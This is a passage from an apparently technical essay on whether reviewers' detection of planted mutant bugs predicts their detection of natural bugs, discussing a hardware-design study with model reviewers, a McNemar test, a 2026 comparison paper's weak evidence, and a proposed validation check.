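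These results are good evidence for using mutants to compare test suites, but they don't show that a reviewer who catches 70% of mutants will catch 70% of natural faults. A test on a basket worth 2.5 fails the same way whether the rounding changed in a two-line edit or in the middle of a 200-line rewrite, but a reader is far more likely to notice the change in the short edit.

Mahmud tested this more directly on 42 hardware designs that had both a mutant and a natural bug from a model. With 12 reviewers, this gave 504 reviews for each kind of bug. Reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in nine (1.8%). Applying Mills's formula to the mutant results would have given an estimate of about nine missed natural bugs instead of 28, although the estimate of all natural bugs, found and missed, would have been only 4% too low.

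A McNemar test on those results gave a p-value below 0.001. That probably overstates the evidence, because the 504 pairs come from 12 models reviewing the same 42 designs. In the full set of 114 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B made about half of the misses. Still, the difference was in the same direction for ten of the 12 models.

Another comparison, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), found a far bigger gap, but its evidence is weak. The best model's F1 score fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real pull requests. The median change was 5 lines in the planted set and 117 in the real one, so size could explain much of the drop. The real pull requests were bug fixes, and a script marked the lines they removed or changed as the bugs. As described, that method could penalise a model for not objecting to a repair. The scoring also looks unreliable, because combining two models'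 findings lowered the detection rate, which should be impossible.

A tester can check the assumption in the same experiment by taking some of the 100 faulty functions from models' own rewrites, like the shop's original one, and using the oracle to confirm what each rewrite changed. If reviewers caught these natural changes about as often as planted ones in pull requests of similar length, the detection rate for planted changes would be a reasonable guide to how often they catch natural ones. If they caught natural changes much less often, that rate would be an overestimate.
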